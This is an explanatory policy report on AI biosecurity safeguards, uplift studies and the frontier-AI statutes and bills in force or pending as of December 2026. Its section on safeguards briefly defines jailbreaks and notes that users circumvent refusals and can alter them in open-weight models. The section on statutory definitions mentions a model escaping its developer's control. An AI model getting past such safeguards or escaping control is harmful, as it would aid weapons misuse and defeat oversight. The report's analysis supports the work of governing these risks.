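# Biosecurity safeguards for AI systems in law, and their circumvention by users

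## Biological uplift, AI safeguards and the laws in force or proposed

Biologists use artificial intelligence (AI) to predict the shapes of proteins, design DNA sequences, analyse genomes and plan experiments. Much of this is dual-use research, meaning legitimate work whose methods or results could also cause harm. A person who wanted to make a biological weapon could use the same systems. Biological uplift is the ability that such a person would gain from AI beyond what they could do without it. Companies that build AI systems try to prevent this with safeguards, which are measures that keep a system from giving harmful help. California, New York and Illinois have laws on the most capable AI models, the European Union has its own rules, and the US Congress has several bills before it, some of which may be included in the annual defence act.

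Safeguards sometimes fail because users circumvent them, which means obtaining help or access that the safeguards should have denied. A law that relies on safeguards can fail in the same way, so its drafters have to decide whether it should also cover anyone besides the AI company, such as the user or the firm that sells made-to-order DNA.

### How an AI system could help with harmful work

This debate involves two kinds of AI system. General-purpose models, such as the large language models behind ChatGPT and Claude, learn from large amounts of text and answer questions on nearly any subject. Biological design tools learn from biological data, such as protein or DNA sequences, and predict or design molecules.

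General-purpose models matter most for people who lack skill. A novice may not understand the technical literature or know which parts of it apply, and has nobody to ask when something goes wrong. A language model can explain published science in plain terms and help work out why an experiment failed. In January, the Federation of American Scientists (2026), a policy organisation in Washington, reported on an expert meeting where several participants stressed that such models could put biological knowledge and problem-solving within reach of a wider range of users, including malicious ones. The think tank CSIS took a similar view in *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*, which cited assessments that placed language models "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices.

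Biological design tools may do more for people who are already experts. Melissa Hopkins of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security writes in *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan* that language models increase the number of people who could make and release a weapon, while some biological models could also increase the maximum harm it would do. In her example, a language model might help someone reproduce a known pathogen, for which medicines exist, whereas a biological model might contribute to a new one that existing medicines would not treat and existing surveillance would not detect.

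The two sorts of system also differ in how people build and share them. *Towards Responsible Governance of Biological Design Tools* (2023) points out that design tools take less computing power to train and that their developers often release them openly, so rules written for language models may fit them badly. Evo 2, which Hopkins described in 2025 as the largest biological model, took about 2.25×10^24 computing operations to train. The threshold in the main federal bill on AI safety is 10^26 operations, roughly 44 times as many.

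How much danger any of this adds is still disputed. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026) points out that a design does nothing until someone makes the physical molecule and tests it, and that many AI designs may not work. This limits the danger from design tools, but it is less reassuring about general-purpose models, which also help with the physical work. The distinction between the two is also getting harder to maintain because language models, as Hopkins notes, can now operate biological models directly, which could give a novice some use of an expert's tool.

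### The safeguards, and who controls them

Developers use four main kinds of safeguard, and each sits in a different place.

Developers train a model to refuse certain requests by rewarding it for declining them. These trained refusals are part of the model itself, because training changes its parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour. A jailbreak is an input that makes a model answer a request it should have refused, and a universal jailbreak works across many requests. The Congressional Research Service reports that OpenAI has offered up to $50,000 for a universal jailbreak of ChatGPT's biological safeguards.

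A classifier is a separate model that screens requests and answers and blocks those it flags as dangerous. It runs on the computers of whoever hosts the main model, so the host can make it stricter or more lenient without retraining anything. A stricter setting blocks more harmful requests but also more legitimate ones. This is a particular problem in biology, where a vaccine researcher and an attacker may ask much the same thing.

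Access checks come before any conversation starts. The company selling the service decides who may have an account, and may ask for proof of identity or of a research post before allowing access to more sensitive functions. It may also exclude whole regions, as Anthropic does.

In monitoring, the host reviews records of past use for signs of misuse and closes the accounts involved. This can catch a pattern that develops over weeks, but by then the user may already have the answer they wanted.

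When people can reach a model only through its developer's own service, the developer controls the trained refusals, classifiers, access checks and monitoring. When another company hosts the model for its customers, some of the control over classifiers, accounts and records can pass to that company. The developer keeps very little control over an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, run and alter. The download includes the trained refusals, but the person running the model can change them, and classifiers, access checks and monitoring remain only if the host chooses to keep them. In *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026), the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, a US panel that advises on biological threats, concludes that companies should keep hardening their safeguards, but that this is not enough because people can run open models with no company watching.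 The same is true of every biological design tool that its makers have released openly.

A legal duty to maintain safeguards therefore works only if someone can maintain them. A large company can easily do this for a product it hosts, but it is much harder to do for a model file that thousands of people have copied.

### Statutes, executive policies, contract conditions and company policies

News reports tend to call all of these "rules". They differ in whom they bind and in what happens to someone who breaks them.

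A statute is a law that a legislature has passed. It binds everyone it names, including companies that have never dealt with the government, and it sets its own penalties. Under California's SB 53, for example, the state attorney general can sue a developer for civil penalties. A statute lasts until the legislature changes it or a court strikes it down. A federal statute can also preempt (displace) state law.

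An executive policy, issued by the president or an agency, directs the government's own staff and affects outsiders only through powers and money that agencies already have. It is also easy to undo. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 tied federal research funding to synthesis screening, which means checking orders for custom DNA or RNA and the customers who place them. President Trump revoked that order and then, as Hopkins recounts, renewed the funding provision in Executive Order 14292. A president also cannot cancel a state law by executive order. Executive Order 14365, of December 2025, directed the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, which is about as far as an order can go. Alan Butler, who directs the Electronic Privacy Information Center, has argued at each step that the president has no authority to eliminate those laws, according to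 Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

A procurement condition is a term in a government purchasing contract, and a funding condition is a term in a research grant. A contractor or laboratory that breaks such a condition can lose the contract or grant, and possibly its chance of later ones, but a company that takes no federal money is not bound by these conditions. The White House's screening policy of 5 November 2026 uses a funding condition to require recipients of federal life-sciences funding to buy synthetic DNA and RNA from certified suppliers. According to the Congressional Research Service, the duties fall on suppliers and their customers, not necessarily on the developers of AI models.

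A company's own policy binds it only for as long as the company chooses. In May 2026, OpenAI published a framework for how it assesses and reduces severe risks, including biological ones. A company can close the account of a user who breaks its terms, but if it departs from its own framework, it faces legal consequences only if a statute imposes them or a regulator can show that it deceived its customers. Anthropic's framework of June 2026 is instead a proposal to governments. It would require developers of frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models) to test for "catastrophic risks", publish what they find and answer to a government agency. Several statutes and bills also use the term "catastrophic risk" for the mass harm they aim to prevent.

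A requirement can take several of these forms over time. Synthesis screening began as a protocol that an association of DNA manufacturers wrote for its members, and it is now a condition of federal funding. Earlier in 2026, a group of scientists, AI companies and biotechnology firms asked Congress in an open letter to make it mandatory, which would require a statute. The screening itself might hardly change, but a statute would also cover buyers who have no federal grant.

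### How a provision gets into the defence act

The National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) is the US law that sets defence policy. Congress has passed one every year for more than sixty years, and now also uses it to pass measures only loosely connected to the armed forces.

The defence bill starts in the House and Senate armed services committees, each of which writes its own version. Committee members add provisions by amendment during a session called the markup. In June 2026 Representative Pat Harrigan got five amendments into the House text for fiscal 2027, including a ban on Chinese optical fibre for the Defense Department and its contractors (Ripon Advance, *Harrigan nails down five amendments in committee-approved 2027 NDAA*, 2026). That ban shows how a statute can create a procurement condition. The same month, Senator Mark Kelly amended the defence bill with an AI provision meant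 to keep humans in charge of lethal force (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'*, 2026).

Each committee's bill then goes to the full chamber, where members can propose further amendments. Next, negotiators led by the "Big Four" (the chair and senior minority member of each armed services committee) merge the House and Senate texts. They can drop or rewrite a provision that one chamber has passed, or add one that neither committee wrote. Both chambers vote on the merged bill, and the president signs or vetoes it. A biosecurity provision in a committee's bill, or even in a bill that the House has passed, is therefore still a proposal.

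The House committee approved the fiscal 2027 bill on 4 June, and the House passed it on 22 July by 216 votes to 212, according to Lee (2026), *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*. Senate Democrats had blocked the Senate's version the week before over the war with Iran. Staff still began merging the texts in September, working from a Senate bill that had cleared only its committee, according to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Holland & Knight. A senator whose proposal was left out of the committee text can therefore add it only in the final negotiation. By early December the talks were in their last stages, and lawmakers expected that the bill might be attached to a stopgap funding measure, according to Jewish Insider's *Senate Democrats to present proposal to end Iran war funding* (2026).

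Sponsors of technology bills put up with all this because the NDAA nearly always becomes law, and most bills do not. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution told the radio programme Marketplace that Trump would have to sign almost anything in the defence bill because he wants the military spending (*The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales*, 2026). West may be a little too confident, because Trump vetoed the fiscal 2021 act, although Congress overrode him, and Adam Smith, the senior Democrat on the House committee, has said he is unsure whether the president would sign a compromise this time. Sponsors also compete for space in the act. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that in November lawmakers were circulating language from at least four bills on chips and chipmaking equipment for the fiscal 2027 act.

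### What is in force in December 2026

In an overview updated on 16 November 2026, the Congressional Research Service found that Congress has enacted no law establishing broad regulatory authority over AI, either in general or in the biological sciences. Federal biosecurity law is patchy even without AI. The only federal scheme the Service identifies with enforceable legal penalties is the Federal Select Agent Program, which covers a limited list of dangerous agents and toxins. Laboratory oversight beyond that list relies on a mixture of federal law, guidance and self-governance.

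The binding law on frontier models therefore comes from the states and Europe. The closest federal bill is the Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act (FRONTIER Act), which Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced on 23 July 2026. It would require the largest developers to publish information, plan for severe risks, report safety incidents and submit to outside review. The office of Lori Trahan of Massachusetts, his Democratic partner on the bill, said the bill would "federalize" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

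| Instrument | Jurisdiction | Kind | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | California | State statute | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| RAISE Act | New York | State statute | Enacted; takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| SB 315 | Illinois | State statute | Enacted |
| AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | European Union | Regulation, directly binding in all member states | Duties apply since 2 August 2025; power to fine since 2 August 2026 |
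| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | United States | Bill | With the House Energy and Commerce Committee; Trahan is rewriting it |
| NDAA for fiscal 2026 | United States | Federal statute | In force since December 2025 |
| NDAA for fiscal 2027 (H.R. 8800 in the House) | United States | Bill | House version passed in July; final text under negotiation |
| National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening | United States | Executive policy that works through funding conditions | Out since 5 November 2026; a federal standards agency has the task of writing the technical standards |

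### What the November 2026 elections change

Democrats won both chambers of Congress on 3 November. By 1 December they held at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, and 56 Senate seats to 44, according to Lau and colleagues. Democrats will take over the committees when the 120th Congress convenes on 3 January 2027. Smith and Senator Jack Reed are in line to chair the two armed services committees, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026), and would then lead the drafting of the next NDAA.

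A bill that has not become law by the end of a Congress expires, so sponsors would have to reintroduce the FRONTIER Act in January. The same applies to smaller bills such as S. 3952, part of which aims to guard against the use of AI to develop biological and chemical threats.

The new version of the FRONTIER Act will probably treat the states differently. As introduced, the bill would bar them from placing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. On 19 November Trahan published an outline with what she calls floor preemption, which would let state laws stand if they are more protective than the federal one. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that the full text had yet to appear. Obernolte has not signed on to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him. The rewrite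 could decide whether any stricter duties in the three state laws in the table continue to apply.

However, Trump remains president, and in March 2026 his White House asked for a "minimally burdensome national standard". A federal AI safety law in 2027 would need Republican votes in the Senate, because Democrats are short of the 60 votes that most bills need to get past a filibuster. It would also need either Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in each chamber to override his veto, and Democrats are well short of that. The Congressional Research Service also mentions a less ambitious option, in which Congress leaves the subject to the executive branch and oversees how it carries out its own policies.

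The states have fewer obstacles. Democrats gained full control of six more state governments in November, and interest in legislating extends to Republicans. Doug Fiefia, a Republican in the Utah legislature, plans to bring back a bill that would make AI companies publish safety protocols and report incidents, according to *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026). He would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government, but he objects to a proposal to freeze state AI rules for three years, which he called "a lifetime in AI."

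## How statutes define the biological harm they aim to prevent

California, New York and Illinois now define catastrophic risk in almost the same words. California's SB 53 defines it as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier model will "materially contribute" to mass casualties or damage. The definition covers biological harm through a clause on models that give "expert-level assistance" to people making or releasing chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. It also covers a model committing a cyberattack or a serious crime without human oversight, or escaping its developer's control.

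These definitions determine which dangers a developer has to assess and plan for, and which incidents it has to report. They do not prohibit a model from giving any particular answer. A developer can leave a real danger out of its plan if a definition is too narrow, and has a reason to block ordinary research if the definition is too broad.

### The wording of each clause

According to the *Guide to the RAISE Act*, an earlier version of New York's bill used a different test, "critical harm", which meant death or serious injury to 100 or more people, or at least $1 billion in damage. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, and the law firm Wiley notes in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) that it brings some key definitions into line with California's. The *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* now repeats SB 53's weapons clause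 word for word, as does Illinois's SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. Both laws take effect on 1 January 2027. *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, calls the Illinois definition "virtually identical" to the other two. A separate Illinois bill, SB 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, also uses the figure of 100 and covers harm that a model "caused or materially enabled".

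Three other texts take different approaches: the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) as Obernolte introduced it, an *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026) that Representative Bob Latta of Ohio proposed for the defence bill, and the *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Companies can sign the code to show that they comply with the AI Act.

| Text | Help or effect that counts | Minimum harm | Information that is already public |
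|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, RAISE Act, SB 315 | "Expert-level assistance in the creation or release" of a CBRN weapon | Death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or over $1 billion in property damage, from one incident | Does not count |
| FRONTIER Act | "Assistance that is not publicly available" in the development or release of a CBRN or cyber weapon | Same as the state laws | Does not count |
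| Latta amendment | Potential to "substantially facilitate the development or deployment" of a CBRN or offensive cyber weapon | None | No exclusion |
| EU code | Enabling CBRN attacks or accidents | None | No exclusion in the description of the risk |

An "expert-level" standard measures the quality of a model's help rather than biological uplift, which is how much the help adds to what the user could do without it. A model could give excellent advice and add very little if the user could have got equally far with a search engine. None of the three state laws defines an expert. A doctoral student who can answer one hard question about cell culture is an expert in some sense, but is a long way from being able to make a weapon.

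The FRONTIER Act judges assistance by whether it is available elsewhere instead of by its quality. An excellent tutorial might therefore not count if a library has a similar one, even though a modest tip could count if nobody could find it elsewhere. Read literally, the clause could also exclude help from a popular chatbot, since anyone can open an account and the help is, in one sense, publicly available. Obernolte is very unlikely to have meant that, and the exclusion later in the same definition is limited to public sources "other than a foundation model" (the statutory term for a broad, general-purpose model). Still, a few extra words in the clause would remove the doubt.

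Latta's "substantially facilitate" comes closest to uplift, because it concerns the effect on the weapon project. It is also the loosest of the American clauses, since a "potential" to facilitate is enough and harm of any size counts. But the amendment uses the definition to set out what AI companies may discuss with one another without breaking antitrust law, so a broad reading would give them more freedom and no new duties. The same words would be much more demanding in a statute with penalties.

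The EU code covers significantly lowering the barriers for malicious actors and significantly increasing the impact they could achieve. Hopkins draws the same distinction between more attackers and worse attacks. The code also covers accidents, whereas the American clauses, in SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act, cover only weapons. If a well-meaning laboratory followed a model's bad advice and released a pathogen by mistake, the code would cover the release, but the American clauses probably would not.

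### The casualty floor and the public-information exclusion

The state laws and the FRONTIER Act set a minimum severity for the harm, and the phrase "foreseeable and material" covers its likelihood. A developer has to apply both tests before anyone is hurt, by asking whether its model could plausibly contribute to an incident of that size.

The exact casualty threshold makes little difference for contagious diseases, because an outbreak started by a weapon could easily pass 50 cases and would then soon pass 100. It matters more for toxins and other agents that do not spread from person to person. A poisoning with ten victims falls below the threshold, and a series of such poisonings might too, because the casualties must come from a "single incident". The RAISE Act and the FRONTIER Act also disregard losses in share value, so a stock-market fall after a small attack would not count towards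 the $1 billion threshold.

The exclusion of public information is harder to apply. It covers a model's output if the same information is "publicly accessible in a substantially similar form" from a source other than a foundation model. Without this exclusion, a law could treat encyclopaedia facts as dangerous and would then cover nearly every model. But the word "form" suggests that the arrangement of the facts matters as well as the facts themselves. The restriction on sources also prevents a developer from defending itself by showing that a competitor's model, or an open-weight model, would have given the same answer.

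### Four cases

A novice who asks for textbook facts is the easiest case. The facts are public, so the state laws and the FRONTIER Act exclude them. Latta's amendment has no such exclusion, but a textbook fact seems unlikely to "substantially" facilitate a weapon. These conclusions could change if a model tutored the novice every day for two months and corrected each misunderstanding, because few people have access to such tutoring, even though the facts are public.

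A model that assembles scattered public facts into a plan is much harder to classify, and this possibility worries many specialists. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, a study led by Amazon researchers, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) raise the concern that models may reduce the time, skill and judgement a non-expert needs to turn dispersed information into a coherent plan. A developer could argue that every sentence of such a plan has a public source and that the exclusion therefore covers all of it. But that reading would make the word "form" redundant, and courts usually try to give each word in a statute some effect. A plan that selects the relevant facts, orders them and fits them to the user's own equipment has a form that no public source shares. The FRONTIER Act makes this a little clearer because its main clause is about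 "assistance", and choosing and arranging facts is assistance even when the facts are public. Its exclusion still uses the word "information", however, so a weaker version of the developer's argument would remain.

Suppose a scientist wants help with a grant application for dual-use research. The help may well be expert-level and specific to an unpublished idea, in which case the exclusion does not apply. The scientist has no plan to create a weapon, but none of the clauses depends on the user's intent, which a developer often cannot determine. The remaining requirement is "foreseeable and material", and help with one grant application is very unlikely to make a mass-casualty attack materially more probable. However, a developer sets its safeguards for all users together, and an attacker could present a request as a grant application.

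The FRONTIER Act partly addresses this problem. It treats risk mitigation as acceptable if it is enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, so the research a model makes possible counts in its favour. The EU code has a looser test. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, a company must determine whether each systemic risk is acceptable and keep adding mitigations until it is.

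The last case is a design tool whose output nobody has tested. Most such tools fall outside SB 53, the other state laws and the FRONTIER Act because they are too specialised to be foundation models. If one did qualify, the exclusion would not help its developer, since a new design is not public. It would be unclear whether the risk was "material", because many designs fail. Researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute made and tested 285 AI-designed genomes for viruses that infect only bacteria, and 16 of them, about one in eighteen, worked, according to Hindustan Times' *AI is already changing biology and medicine, but guardrails are necessary*. A single untested design is therefore a poor basis for a weapon, but the tool could seriously help a laboratory that can make and test several hundred. Latta's wording suits this case best, since it applies to AI of any kind and depends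 only on potential.

### Attempts to measure uplift

All these answers depend on how much difference AI makes in practice, which researchers have tried to find out by experiment. The best evidence on laboratory work comes from a trial by Active Site, a non-profit in Cambridge, Massachusetts. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), published in February, reports the results. According to a co-author's note for METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, OpenAI's o3 model had outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. The trial was run because nobody knew whether a novice could use that knowledge at a laboratory bench.

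The team recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience and randomly assigned them to two groups. One group of 76 could use the internet but no AI. The other 77 could use both the internet and the leading models of mid-2025 from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, with the safety classifiers switched off. For eight weeks, the participants worked alone on tasks that together imitate the steps for making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The virus was a harmless one that laboratories use to carry genes. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from.

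Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%), a difference that could easily be due to chance. The AI group did somewhat better on most of the individual tasks, particularly keeping human cells alive, where 68.8% succeeded compared with 55.3% of the internet group. Its members also tended to get further through the procedures before stopping. Hong and colleagues combined all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. They made this calculation after seeing the results, and the plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, which includes the possibility that AI made success less likely.

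So the trial does not establish that AI was useless. The team had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to finish, but far fewer in either group did. Because success was so rare, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. Hong and colleagues caution against treating their results as a worst-case estimate, because models and users will both improve. The trial also left out parts of the real problem, such as obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory.

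One explanation for why the models helped so little is tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that people gain by doing laboratory work and can hardly learn from text. Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource, ahead of any AI model, which fits this explanation well. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) re-examined the chat records and laboratory notebooks with colleagues at the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio and the research organisation RAND. In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, they report that the models also gave a good deal of wrong advice. In the DNA assembly task, the original analysis credited 56 people in the AI group with ordering the right materials, but many of them had ordered several candidates and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 used both the right materials and the right method in their final attempt, and 12 of those (41%) succeeded.

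That makes hands-on skill seem a smaller obstacle than it first appeared, although nobody can know how the others would have done with better advice. Rodriguez and colleagues add that 2026 models no longer make these mistakes and handle badly written questions better, and they expect that a new trial could find more uplift. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, another SecureBio group, go further in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (2026), arguing that the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills. The trial provides mixed evidence for this claim. More than half of the novices without AI learned to keep cells alive, which the trial's designers had thought would be difficult, but about 95% of all participants never completed the core tasks.

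The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) describes a study with eight sets of biosecurity-related computer tasks, in which novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. Two earlier exercises in planning an attack used models that are now very old. An OpenAI study of 100 people using GPT-4 found at most a mild, statistically insignificant uplift, and a RAND exercise with models from the summer of 2023 found no significant difference between plans made with and without AI.

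Even on a written test, a person using a model may score lower than the model does alone. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports that on SecureBio's virology test, experts averaged 22%, novices with AI scored 28%, and the latest models on their own scored between 55% and 61%. A user who knows some biology may do better than a novice because, as the review points out, they can ask more precise questions and judge the replies. A trial with complete beginners could therefore understate the risk from a biology graduate.

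Newer studies have not settled the matter. Gupta and colleagues asked non-experts to write attack plans for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Some worked from the start with an Amazon model that had not yet been released, some had only a search engine, and some wrote a plan without the model and then revised it with the model. Subject experts graded the plans without knowing who had used the model. By one measure, the model gave expert-level instruction in all four fields, but Gupta and colleagues confirmed "material uplift", meaning a statistically significant improvement of meaningful size over public tools, only for radiological weapons.

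This may be the most useful result for wording a statute. The biological advice in that study could have counted as "expert-level assistance" under SB 53 but would not have met a test based on measured uplift, so the same model could be covered by one law but not another.

Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes a small trial of the AI company's new Beam model. Novices planned how to reconstruct a virus that could serve as a weapon, and graders looked for 14 elements that a workable plan should contain. Nobody did any laboratory work, and the results were not statistically significant. Reflection compared Beam with Kimi K3, an existing open-weight model. This is a sensible way to estimate how much another release adds to the danger, but it is the wrong comparison for the public-information exclusion, which does not treat another foundation model as a public source.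 Reflection has begun laboratory trials for more capable models.

### The thresholds that companies use

Under the RAISE Act, SB 315 and the FRONTIER Act, large developers set their own thresholds for deciding whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk. These thresholds therefore largely determine what the legal definitions mean in practice.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 rates a model "High" in biology if it could meaningfully help novices create a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI measures this help relative to the tools available in 2021. The fixed date, like the statutory phrase about foundation models, keeps a new model from looking harmless merely because the previous one was nearly as capable. Reflection's comparison with Kimi K3 has the opposite effect, because each capable model released raises the baseline for the next one.

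Anthropic's CB-1 threshold covers significant help with known chemical or biological weapons for people with only a basic technical background. Its CB-2 threshold covers help for more capable users with novel weapons that could do far more damage. SB 53 does not make this distinction, and both kinds of help would qualify as expert-level assistance if the risk were foreseeable and material.

During 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all strengthened their safeguards because they could no longer rule out that their models would help people with little scientific training develop biological weapons, according to the Hindustan Times. Scott Wisor of the non-profit Secure AI later testified on a state bill that three leading companies had reported, in their own safety evaluations, that their models could give meaningful assistance in building such a weapon, according to Capitol Wolf. In its June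 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic judges that the models have not crossed the CB-2 threshold, but says that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

A cautious company may add safeguards because it "cannot rule out" a danger, which requires much less evidence than finding that the danger exists. A risk that nobody can rule out may still be too small to be "material" in law. But a company that has publicly said it cannot rule out a danger would have great difficulty arguing later that the danger was not foreseeable.

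### A number or a standard

Some people would prefer the law to name a measurable quantity, so that developers can tell in advance whether their models are covered and regulators can compare companies' results. Both are very difficult at present. Gupta and colleagues show that studies differ in whom they count as a non-expert, what they compare the model with, which parts of an attack they include and how they grade the plans. The size of the attack also varies. Their own scenarios begin at 100 casualties, while the statutes begin just above 50. They also cite a review in which no company's model report met a standard set of criteria for reporting chemical and biological tests. When companies also choose their own thresholds, a vague statute could let each company decide for itself whether it has a problem.

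Law often works without numerical thresholds. Negligence cases depend on what a reasonable person could have foreseen, and securities law requires companies to disclose what is "material" without giving a percentage. Courts and regulators clarify these terms case by case. They can also apply a standard in light of new evidence, such as the improvement that Rodriguez and colleagues found in 2026 models, whereas a number in a statute stays the same until the legislature amends it.

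If a statute covered only models with statistically significant uplift in a laboratory trial, a trial like Active Site's would miss a doubling in the odds of success nearly two times in three, and the law would then not apply to the developer. A developer could improve its chances of avoiding the law by running a smaller trial. Laboratory uplift is also only loosely connected with the danger that the statutes describe. In Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters thought that if a future trial found fivefold uplift, the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as high, but no trial can check that forecast directly.

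People can count the dead and injured after an attack, and estimate them beforehand from what they know of a disease. Uplift is a comparison that changes with the person, the task, the model and the baseline, so the figure of 50 casualties is not evidence that uplift could be measured by a number too.

On present evidence, "foreseeable and material" is therefore the better legal test, provided that developers cannot choose whatever measurement suits them when applying it. A statute could require them to publish who took part in their uplift tests, which tools the comparison group had, which tasks the tests covered, and the smallest effect the tests could have detected. A regulator could then distinguish evidence of no uplift from a trial too small to detect any.

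## Which AI systems and companies a statute covers

A dangerous model can meet a statute's definition of catastrophic risk and still fall outside the law, because each statute also limits which models and companies it covers. These limits can be based on the amount of computing used to train the model, the developer's revenue or spending, or what the model can do. The American laws and the FRONTIER Act combine training compute with the developer's revenue or spending. The EU's AI Act starts with training compute but also lets the regulator consider capability.

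### Training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. SB 53, the RAISE Act, SB 315 and the FRONTIER Act all set their training compute threshold at 10^26 operations. The count includes the original training run and any later training by the developer, so a company cannot stay below the threshold by splitting the training into stages.

Lawmakers like to use compute because a developer can estimate it before training begins, whereas nobody knows what a model can do until it exists. California's Department of Technology must review SB 53's definitions every year. The law's text, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) in the AGORA database of AI legislation, requires the department to consider whether developers can know in advance if the law will apply to them, how simple this is to determine, and whether outsiders can check the answer.

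Compute does well on the first two points but badly on the third, because companies often keep their figures private. The think tank Brookings wrote that no current model passes 10^26 operations and that five to eight companies fall under SB 53. A law firm's briefing, Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, says that a handful of models do pass that threshold. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 4 took 5×10^26 operations, but calls the figure speculative. Brookings is probably wrong that no model passes the threshold, but an outsider would struggle to prove it.

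Training compute is also only a rough guide to a model's ability. Epoch combines the results of many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in January 2026, scores 148 and Grok 4 scores 147, a difference within the margins of error. Yet Epoch estimates that Grok 4 took about 86 times as much compute to train, so a threshold of 10^26 operations covers Grok 4 but not Kimi K2.5.

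### Revenue and spending

Revenue thresholds spare companies that could not easily afford to comply, but they do not measure how dangerous a model is. In California, New York and Illinois, a frontier developer counts as "large" if it and its affiliates had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. A smaller company that exceeds the compute threshold still has some lighter duties, such as reporting serious safety incidents.

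California narrowed its law before passing it. An analysis by the California Legislature shows that late amendments raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, excluded models below the compute threshold, and removed the attorney general's power to adjust the definitions by regulation. New York's original RAISE Act used a spending test. According to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), it covered companies that spent more than $5 million on computing for a single frontier model and more than $100 million in total. That test would have covered a company that had raised billions and sold nothing. The final version uses California's revenue test and would place such a company in the lower tier.

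The FRONTIER Act, as Obernolte introduced it in the U.S. House of Representatives, sets thresholds for both revenue and spending over the previous 36 months. A large developer is one that has earned more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. A very large developer has earned more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* from Rep. Trahan's office, each tier carries the duties of the tiers below it, and very large developers must also accept continuing assessment by government-licensed outside bodies.

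Spending mostly determines which companies fall in the large tier, since the other threshold, $50 million over three years, averages less than $17 million a year. A company with $100 million in annual revenue that had spent $2 billion on AI would be large under the federal bill but not under the state laws. A profitable conglomerate that had spent only $400 million on AI would be large under the state laws if it had trained one model above the compute line, but the bill would put it in the lowest tier.

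A new Under Secretary of Commerce could raise any of these thresholds by regulation, but could not lower them. This is odd, because the bill requires the Under Secretary to take account of advances in algorithms, and better algorithms let developers reach the same ability with less compute. If dangerous models were trained with well under 10^26 operations, only Congress could lower the threshold to cover them.

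### Capability

A capability test would cover a model based on what it can do, such as solving problems in a virology laboratory. This approach fits the danger best of the three but is the hardest to apply. A small developer would have to pay for testing just to learn whether the law applied to it, and researchers still disagree about how to measure biological uplift.

The AI Act draws on both approaches. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk", which brings the strictest duties, if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure. The European Commission can also designate a model below that line, using criteria such as its training data, its results on capability tests and its number of users. The Commission can raise or lower the threshold itself as algorithms and hardware improve.

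| Text | Compute line | Money test |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, RAISE Act, SB 315 | Over 10^26 operations | Large developer: over $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year |
| FRONTIER Act, as introduced | Over 10^26 operations | Over 36 months. Large: over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending. Very large: over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending |
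| EU AI Act, systemic-risk rules | Over 10^25 operations, or designation by the Commission | None |

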